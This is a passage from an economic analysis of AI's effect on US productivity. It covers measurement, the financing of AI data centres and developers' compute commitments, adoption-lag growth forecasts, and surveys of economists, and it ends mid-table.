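Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, thinks AI use has begun to raise measured output. In a February 2026 Financial Times article, he estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

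Just before he published the article, official statisticians had cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. But the revision removed only about 400,000 jobs from a total of around 160 million, so it raised productivity growth by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the 2.7 percent productivity growth must come from output growth and from hiring that was weak even before the revision.

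The calculation also cannot identify the cause. Brynjolfsson points to a small group of firms that use AI agents to complete whole projects in hours instead of weeks, though he also says several more periods of growth are needed to confirm a trend. These firms may well have gained a lot, but most executives in the surveys in the previous section reported no effect on their firm's productivity.

His own theory is another reason for caution. The overshoot in official figures should come only after firms slow their investment in unrecorded capital, and in early 2026 most had barely begun to reorganise around AI. A few early adopters could already have reached that stage, but the country as a whole probably had not.

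Slok joked that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data available in February, and said that a J-curve might or might not explain this. His remark is compatible with his large estimate of AI's contribution to growth, because that estimate covers spending on AI, not what firms gain from using it.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute most of the pickup in growth to causes that predate generative AI.

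This argument is strong for the years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but weaker for 2025 and 2026. If a boost from the pandemic years faded just as AI began to help, growth could stay at the same rate and AI's contribution wouldn't show up in the average. Carollo and colleagues also completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strongest quarter. They think productivity growth may rise further as firms learn to use AI, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about whether the gains are already visible.

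Comparing industries is a way to look for AI's effect without relying on the national average. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, the most exposed industries should be pulling further ahead. The comparison would miss gains that spread evenly across industries, though there is no sign of that in the adoption data.

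Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw a clearer effect in information and communications technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He concluded that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity growth. These industries use AI more than most, but they also sell AI and the computing power behind it. Rising sales of AI would raise their output per worker even if their staff worked as before.

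### What the latest quarter adds

Productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was the highest in six years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put it at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and revised it to 4.9 percent in December, mainly because output had grown faster than first estimated. Hours worked did not change.

An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The actual gain over the three months was about 1.2 percent, half of the 2.4 percent growth over the full year. In the other three quarters, productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent. The year-on-year rate of 2.4 percent is also slightly below the 2.7 percent that Brynjolfsson estimated for 2025, so the harvest he described has not yet brought faster growth.

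Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019. That is fast compared with the previous business cycle, which was unusually weak, but barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

Economists have other explanations for the latest figures. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that businesses have invested heavily in equipment and research, and that many workers found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to become good at them. If experience is the cause, the gains should fade as fewer workers are still learning their jobs, whereas gains from AI should grow as adoption spreads.

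Building AI can raise recorded productivity too. In Furman's simulation, stronger demand raises GDP by 0.6 percent while unemployment falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Output per worker therefore rises by roughly 0.3 percent over about two years, even though the simulation includes no benefit from using AI. Some of that increase may come from longer hours rather than more output per hour. The effect is small, but the productivity gain economists are looking for from AI use is also small.

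Furman himself thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, though he calls the signs debatable. That seems about right.

### AI output that GDP does not show

Official figures might also miss output that AI already produces. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the quality-adjusted quantity of AI produced in the United States has been growing by more than 2,000 percent a year. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute.

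One estimate of spending on AI computing is based on the electricity that AI data centres use. It multiplies the hours of chip time that electricity could power by the rental price per hour. By this estimate, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.

| Yearly growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
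| AI output adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Most of the difference comes from falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price of a given amount of text at the same performance fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also produce longer answers, about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by about 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. They assumed that half of all computing power runs models for users, so spending on this use also grew about 2.4-fold:

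2.44 × 16 ≈ 39

So the quantity of AI that users received grew about 39-fold in a year. Training grew about ninefold, because developers had more computing power and needed about two thirds less of it each year to reach the same performance. Together, the two grew about 24-fold.

These numbers do not mean that measured GDP growth is far too low. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for AI summaries of contracts and a year later gets 16 times as many for the same money. If its clients receive the same legal advice, GDP should not rise. A statistician who adjusted for quality would record 16 times as much output at the AI company, but also 16 times as many inputs at the law firm, and the two would cancel out in GDP.

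When a household pays for a chatbot, no second firm's accounts offset the gain in quality, so a better quality adjustment would raise GDP. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all improvements in AI sold to businesses pass directly into final output. Growth would then have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

Even this upper bound depends heavily on how statisticians weight a product whose price is falling fast. By the paper's figures, revenue from AI services was about 0.1 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.2 percent in 2024. A 39-fold increase adds almost 4 points to growth if it is weighted at 2023 prices, when AI was expensive, but only about 0.2 points at 2024 prices. The BEA's usual formula averages the two results and gives about 2 points, which is not very informative when they differ by a factor of almost twenty.

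The paper's measure of "AI GDP" has the same problem. It treats the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The sector produced $251 billion in 2025, about as much as the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices, its output would be worth $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. But nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use AI for many more things once it becomes cheap, and most of the added uses are worth much less to them than the first few.

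Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that relying on benchmark scores is another weakness of their measure. A model that reaches a given score for a tenth of the price may not be ten times as useful, especially to someone who only wants help with an email. Because their measure starts from computing power instead of revenue, it includes free chatbots, which GDP largely misses. Free services can make people better off without raising measured output, so their value is a reason to look beyond GDP, but it doesn't show that there is a hidden productivity boom.

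Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change headline growth much. Earlier research on the internet similarly found that some digital output went unmeasured, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace workers as well as help them. People's time and attention limited the internet's gains, but AI that worked on its own would not face the same limit.

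If that happens, the price of AI may depend more on the wages it saves than on the cost of last year's model. Prices would then fall more slowly or rise, and growth in AI capacity would show up in revenue without any quality adjustment. GDP could start to rise quickly after years in which it barely reflected AI's growth.

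## Whether the spending can last until the returns arrive

AI developers order computing power years before they know how much of it customers will pay for. If revenue comes later than they expect, lenders and shareholders may stop funding new data centres before AI's economic gains arrive. Developers would then have less computing power for training, so better models would also arrive later.

Amodei estimates the wait for a data centre at one to two years. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh finds in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that securing grid capacity and permits can take several years. In October 2025, investors lent $27 billion for Hyperion, a Meta data centre that should open in 2029.

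### A trillion dollars of computing power

Anthropic buys less computing power than its chief executive's expectations for AI would suggest. Amodei explained why to Patel in February 2026. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would rise from about $10 billion a year to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, well in advance. If revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

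| Revenue growth | Yearly rate, end of 2026 | Yearly rate, end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Suppose a company thinks tenfold growth is 80 percent likely and that growth will otherwise be fivefold. If it orders $1 trillion of computing a year, it has a 20 percent chance of ruin. If it orders $250 billion, it survives either way, but with tenfold growth it has to turn away about three quarters of the demand. Most managers would order much closer to $250 billion, even though they think tenfold growth is more likely. Amodei is in a similar position, because he is confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue will follow.

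Patel objected that anyone who really expected a data centre full of geniuses would buy $5 trillion of computing, since the geniuses could found their own companies if existing firms did not hire them. Amodei replied that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would bring only some additional gain, and that a rival who tried it might go bankrupt first. He also thought the industry as a whole was already building about as much as Patel expected. He roughly estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost several trillion dollars a year.

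A company that ordered too many computers could sublet them, renegotiate its leases or sell shares, so bankruptcy is less certain than Amodei suggests. But it would be trying to do this just as everyone learned that demand was weak.

### Anthropic's accounts in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth from one quarter to the next fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. At the third-quarter pace, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth in Amodei's bankruptcy example. Tenfold growth would require about 78 percent a quarter. One slower quarter after an exceptionally fast one is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how easily a plan that depends on tenfold growth could go wrong.

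Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The risk depends on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly, $895 billion is about $90 billion a year over ten years, or $180 billion a year over five. Revenue is running at $68 billion a year. If it kept growing at the third-quarter pace, it would pass $90 billion a year within one quarter and $180 billion within three, although Anthropic also has other bills to pay. The company does not need tenfold growth to meet these commitments, but it cannot afford for revenue to level off.

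AI companies can also lose money by ordering too little computing in advance, as Anthropic evidently did. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributes mainly to computing bought at short notice. Such computing costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

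Amodei described both mistakes to Patel using a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for computing. The company uses some of that computing to serve customers, which brings in $3 for each dollar spent on it, and uses the rest for research. The middle row of the table is his example, and the other two rows apply the same 3-to-1 ratio.

| Computing for customers | Computing for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
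|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Weak demand therefore leaves more computing power for research at first, which could even make the next model arrive sooner. The slowdown comes later, when a company that is losing money has to pay for its next data centre.

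### Who pays for construction

The largest technology companies can wait longer for returns because they have other profits. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that companies had paid for most of the buildout from their own cash flow. This is changing as spending rises. The four largest spenders invested 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion these companies need for additional computing between 2025 and 2028.

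His main example is Hyperion. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed about 90 percent of the $30 billion cost at 6.58 percent interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time. It can leave early, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. Neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. According to the rating agency Moody's, $660 billion of the large technology companies' $970 billion in lease commitments is also missing from their balance sheets.

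Such guarantees make construction depend less on AI revenue in the short run, because Meta can pay from its advertising business. They also make it harder to see how much the companies would owe if demand fell short.

AI developers have no such business to fall back on, but suppliers can guarantee their debt. In November 2025, when Anthropic earned less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors agreed to provide for the programme. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading developers.

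Later deals suggest that financing has become more expensive. The QTS row comes from 鲍's article *科技基建融资代价高昂* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, and the last row comes from the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing*.

| Date | Purpose of the debt | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Hyperion, for Meta | $27 billion | 6.58% |
| By August 2026 | Chips for Anthropic, with Broadcom's support | $24 billion | 5.75% |
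| By August 2026 | Chips for Anthropic, without support | $4.5 billion | 8.5% |
| August 2026 | QTS data centre, linked to Microsoft | $3.9 billion | 7.23% |
| October 2026 | More chips for Anthropic | $9 billion | Over 10% (offered) |

Investors wanted to buy six times as much QTS debt as was on sale in August. In November, QTS tried to raise another $800 million but settled for about $300 million, according to JRJ's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026). Some investors disliked the price, and others already held as much QTS debt as their rules allowed. QTS's owner, the investment firm Blackstone, did not want to pay much more, because lenders to its other companies might then demand the same. According to 钛媒体's *黑石集团预计Anthropic上市后或无法获得投资级评级，融资成本面临上升压力*, Blackstone also no longer expects Anthropic to get an investment-grade credit rating as soon as it lists its shares.

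Interest rates on government debt have also risen, so not all of the increase reflects doubts about AI. Lenders are still lending, but more selectively. A developer whose revenue keeps multiplying can afford 10 percent interest, but one whose revenue has stalled probably cannot.

### From less computing power to later models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI. From 2019 to 2025, both developers' computing power and the length of software task that AI could complete grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Slower growth in computing then holds back both the scale of training and the quality of the algorithms, and they derive a simple rule:

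growth in task length = constant × growth in computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, this rule implies that AI able to complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards a harder goal has to happen after the slowdown. Models have since improved faster than the seven-month trend, so the dates matter less than the size of the delays. OpenAI also projected a gradual slowdown, whereas a funding crisis could be more abrupt.

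The rule has only limited support from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, each with the same design in several sizes. They found that task length rose with training computation roughly as their theory predicts, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a weaker link between computing and progress, in which developers need four times as much research computing to double the pace of progress. Cutting research computing in half would then slow progress by about 29 percent. The two models differ most if funding merely stops growing. In the first, progress eventually stops once computing power levels off, while in the second it continues and accelerates because the most capable AI systems make research ten times as fast with the same computers.

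Whitfill and colleagues say their rule would fail if AI researchers could improve algorithms without more computing power. METR's finding that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic makes that more plausible, though Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. In that case, late revenue would probably still delay better models, but by less than their rule implies.

The delay would also take a while to begin. Even if lenders withdraw in 2027, most data centres that already have funding will open, so developers might not run short of computing capacity until 2028 or 2029.

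### Railways, fibre and ageing chips

Van Nieuwerburgh puts average US railway investment at about 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and telecom and fibre investment at about 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003. AI construction would average about 2.8 percent through 2032 if companies built everything they have announced or planned. He notes that financial stress often follows such booms when demand falls short or credit tightens. Railway and telecom investors lost a lot of money, but the tracks stayed in use and the fibre later carried internet traffic.

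An AI data centre would keep much less of its value through a long wait. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt site costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and power supply. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, it is worth $1.8 billion after four years. The site has then lost almost half its value, even if the building and power supply have lost none. The building may also need expensive changes, because newer chips use more power and need different cooling. The grid connection is probably the closest equivalent to a railway's track.

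Developers who returned after a crash would therefore have to buy most of their equipment again, so the crash would set back training more than the telecom crash set back the internet. Other firms might benefit in the meantime, since owners of idle chips would rent them out cheaply. The crash would delay better models, but firms could afford to use existing ones more, so it might harm economic output less than it harms AI progress.

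### The end of the boom in Furman's simulation

Furman simulated what would happen to the US economy if data-centre growth ended and the stock market lost its AI gains. Economic growth was about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Van Nieuwerburgh, by contrast, told Columbia Business School, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers".

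Furman's figure is low largely because foreign producers would lose most of the equipment orders. EPI's estimates are somewhat higher. If share prices fell from 40 to 30 times company earnings, households would lose about $10 trillion and cut spending by 0.65 percent of GDP. EPI thinks a sudden loss of both AI investment and stock-market gains could bring a weak economy close to recession.

Neither calculation includes a wave of defaults. EPI cites the crash of 2001 as some reassurance, because shareholders lost their money but banks did not fail one after another, since companies had raised most of their outside funds by selling shares. That comparison becomes less reassuring as AI companies borrow more. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, predicts that debt will play a growing role but still describes the risks to financial stability as moderate.

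A fall in AI spending could hurt AI development much more than the economy. The imports that would limit the damage to US GDP are mostly the computers that developers need for their next models, so a fall that barely showed up in growth figures could still set AI back by years.

### Too much computing power or too little

There is good evidence that computing capacity is currently in short supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Anthropic is paying high prices for computing at short notice. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong growth in cloud computing in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

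Those who see overbuilding point out that a useful technology can still be a poor investment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) finds solid revenue at the largest chip and cloud companies but signs of a bubble elsewhere, including in speculative data-centre projects and some privately held AI developers. EPI adds that AI could greatly raise productivity without earning its makers much profit, in which case they would struggle to pay for their computers even if economic output rose on time. Competition has already led to price cuts and discounts that reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

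Some of today's demand also depends on continued investment, because AI developers rent computing from the large cloud companies partly with investors' money. If investors lost confidence, demand and funding would fall together. The shortage is real, but it mostly shows that companies ordered too little one or two years ago. It is much weaker evidence that customers will pay for the data centres that open in 2029.

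## How forecasters turn adoption lags into growth rates and dates

To forecast how much AI will add to growth, economists have to assume how much it will eventually add to output and how long firms will take to adopt it. Two forecasters who agree on the eventual gain can still make growth forecasts for the next few years that differ sixfold, because one expects faster adoption.

Suppose AI would raise output by 20 percent if people used it everywhere it helps, and that use rises from 10 to 90 percent of that full level. Output then rises by 80 percent of 20, or 16 points. This adds about 3.2 points to growth each year if the rise in use takes 5 years, 1.1 points if it takes 15, and 0.5 points if it takes 30.

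These are averages. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and economists often describe this with a logistic curve. If u is the share of possible use that people have reached, and T is the number of years from 10 to 90 percent, AI's yearly contribution to growth is

20 × (4.39 / T) × u × (1 − u)

| Years from 10 to 90 percent use | Points a year at 10 percent use | Points a year at 50 percent use | Average |
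|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Early growth is a poor guide to the eventual gain. AI that eventually raises output by 20 percent and takes 15 years to spread adds about half a percentage point to annual growth at first, but so does AI that raises output by 7 percent and takes five years. Five years later, the slower technology adds about 1.3 points a year and its contribution is still rising, while the faster one's has fallen back to half a point because almost everyone who can use it already does.

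Firms may also need time between adopting AI and gaining from it. If they all need three years to reorganise, the extra growth starts three years later but is just as fast. Slow adoption, by contrast, makes growth weaker during the surge. Either way, the extra growth ends once adoption is complete, so anyone who forecasts permanently faster growth also has to assume that AI keeps improving or speeds up research.

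### Two estimates from the same formula

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast an effect ten times as large. Both forecasts multiply the same four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
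| Share of GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The formula contains no dates, so forecasters add the timing themselves. They estimate how many tasks firms will find profitable to automate within ten years, then divide the total gain by ten to get a yearly rate. If Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent gain took twenty years instead, it would add only 0.34 points a year to growth.

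Differing estimates of how much work AI can affect are the largest source of the gap, ahead of timing. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's figure of 50 percent for profitable automation, his total would have been 1.4 percent. If firms automated every task he thinks AI can affect, it would still be only 2.9 percent. Acemoglu expects slow adoption, but he mainly forecasts that the gain will be small rather than late.

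In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu allowed that models might make tremendous progress within a few years and do much more than the 4.6 percent of tasks in his estimate (23 percent of 20 percent), but he thought this unlikely. Models have since improved enormously, but his forecast has barely changed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that in June 2026 he put the ten-year TFP gain at roughly 0.55 percent. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* that in April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation will come in the next few years.

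Acemoglu could be right that firms still find few uses of AI profitable. But if AI can now do more tasks and the total gain is no larger, firms must be automating a smaller share of those tasks or saving less on each one. The 2024 inputs give no reason to expect either.

### Scenarios for 2030

A more recent version of the formula has adoption as a separate input that changes every year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, approximate the gain as

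TFP gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

Their middle scenario for the start of 2030 gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. For mid-2026, they assume that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people use it for those tasks 10 percent of the time. They chose the 10 percent by judgement, setting it below the share of firms that report using AI in Census surveys.

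All three scenarios start from these values for tasks and use. The third row of the table follows from the logistic adoption curves that Korinek and colleagues use.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI in 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Years for that share to rise from 10 to 90 percent | 19 | 9 | 6 |
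| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable and investors supply more of it.

Today's figures fit all three scenarios. The formula implies that AI had raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.38 percent by mid-2026, close to Furman's estimate of half a point. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. In the substantial scenario, more than two fifths of the GDP gain arrives in the final year. Korinek and colleagues accept that the muted effects on jobs so far could mean AI's impact will stay modest or a much larger change has only just begun. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions.

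The formula multiplies the share of tasks AI could affect by the share of those tasks people use it for. Doubling the first share and halving the second would leave TFP unchanged, so national productivity figures alone cannot show whether output is held back by slow adoption or by limits on what AI can do.

The dates may also be too early. Firms in the model gain as soon as they use AI for a task, so a productivity J-curve would delay those gains. The longer-term gains could also be larger than the model predicts, because it leaves out robots.

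Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI, and the public apparently expects an adoption lag too. The median respondent thought AI would be able to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but that people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. When put into the model, the survey answers imply a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

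### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports growth forecasts from five groups under different assumptions about AI. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

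Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, it is an assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms people on most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or technical difficulties could delay the use of such systems.

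On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table shows median forecasts for annual GDP growth, with company employees and policy researchers grouped as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
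| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 are around 2 percent, so a forecast of 2.5 percent is less cautious than it looks. Economists also expected TFP growth to rise from about 1 percent a year to 1.2 percent by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050. The rise by 2050 is about as large as the one Karger and colleagues attribute to the late-1990s information technology boom.

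When economists explained why powerful AI would raise growth so little, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Many compared AI to electricity, cars or personal computers. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips. Some expected a productivity J-curve, and several thought much of the gain would count as capital growth rather than TFP growth.

The median economist in the survey expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of US work hours in 2030 and 40 percent in 2050. If AI could eventually assist with all work hours, a logistic curve through those two points would take about 50 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The period would be shorter if AI couldn't help with much of the work, but adoption would still be far slower than in Korinek's substantial scenario. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected people to do 38 percent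 of their work without generative AI in 2050.

The forecasts for 2025–2029 give little information about the effects of rapid progress, because they cover the years before AI has to reach the abilities described. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more useful because they cover a period around fifteen years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, at no higher cost. For those years, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent. GDP in 2050 would then be about 25 percent larger than in the economists' overall forecast.

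An adoption lag alone can hardly explain such a small effect, because firms are unlikely to go fifteen years without adopting a cheaper and better replacement for most of their staff. Economists who expect 3.5 percent growth must also be expecting lasting bottlenecks, strict regulation or political upheaval, and some did mention these. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to the historical growth figures shown in the survey. The economists were also far from certain. For 2045–2049 with rapid progress, the median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent and the same chance of growth below 1 percent.

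The sample also has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts but ended up with 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published growth forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He points out that many economists' forecasts assume no further progress in AI, while people at AI companies forecast the effects of much better systems. The two estimates from 2024 fit his description of economists' forecasts. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent reflected what he then thought AI could do, and Aghion and Bunel relied on ratings of the tasks GPT-4 could help with.

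Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2025–2029. About 84 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent comes from disagreement about how fast GDP would grow given the same AI progress, and only 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

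The last figure is tiny because these economists think rapid progress would not change growth much. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

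The same method could give the opposite result among people who think rapid AI progress would bring growth of 20 percent. If one of them puts the chance of rapid progress at 5 percent and another at 50 percent, their growth forecasts will differ by about eight percentage points, entirely because they disagree about how likely that progress is.

The method also combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably too small to reverse the result, since the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that two people reading the same description could imagine quite different AI systems. Based on the written explanations, they think this had a limited effect. They also mention that another panel, surveyed in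 February 2026, considered rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts.

The two conclusions are compatible. Cunningham compared forecasts that assume AI affects anywhere from a few percent of tasks to nearly all of them. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions of AI and found that economists still disagreed about what would follow. In Korinek's scenarios, AI's abilities and its adoption matter about equally, because the share of tasks AI affects is 2.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and the share done with AI is three times as large. Better models would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement about growth.

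### Whether a predicted delay can be tested

Critics often complain that the delay view fits any result, because its supporters can credit AI if productivity rises and say the gains are still coming if it stays flat.

Some invented but plausible numbers show when the complaint is fair. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI's gains are large but delayed and that they are small. Over the next few years, flat productivity has a probability of 80 percent if the gains are delayed and 95 percent if they are small. If productivity does stay flat, belief in the delay should fall to

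0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46 percent

A few years without measured gains from AI are very weak evidence against large, delayed gains. Ten years are stronger evidence, because most delays should be over by then. If a decade without measured gains has a 20 percent chance of occurring when gains are large but delayed, and a 95 percent chance when they are small, a forecaster who began with 50 percent belief in large, delayed gains would end at about 17 percent. A forecaster who still used 80 percent instead of 20 percent after ten years would end at 46 percent, because such a decade would be almost as likely in either case.

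With the same numbers, an early surge in productivity would be much more informative than a few flat years. A surge would have a 20 percent chance of happening if the gains are large and a 5 percent chance if they are small, so seeing one would raise the probability of large gains from 50 to 80 percent. Real data are less clear. US productivity is not flat now, and forecasters have to say in advance how much of any increase they will credit to AI.

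Forecasters who expect small gains should also make predictions that could be proved wrong. Frey (2026) does so more than most in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. He argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, and that the US would be lucky to match the computer age, when its output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year. Several years of faster growth caused mainly by AI would prove him wrong.

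Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy. That claim can't be tested alone, but they also give growth rates and a period. The table lists their forecast and other dated forecasts, along with results that would be evidence against large, delayed gains.

| Date | Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
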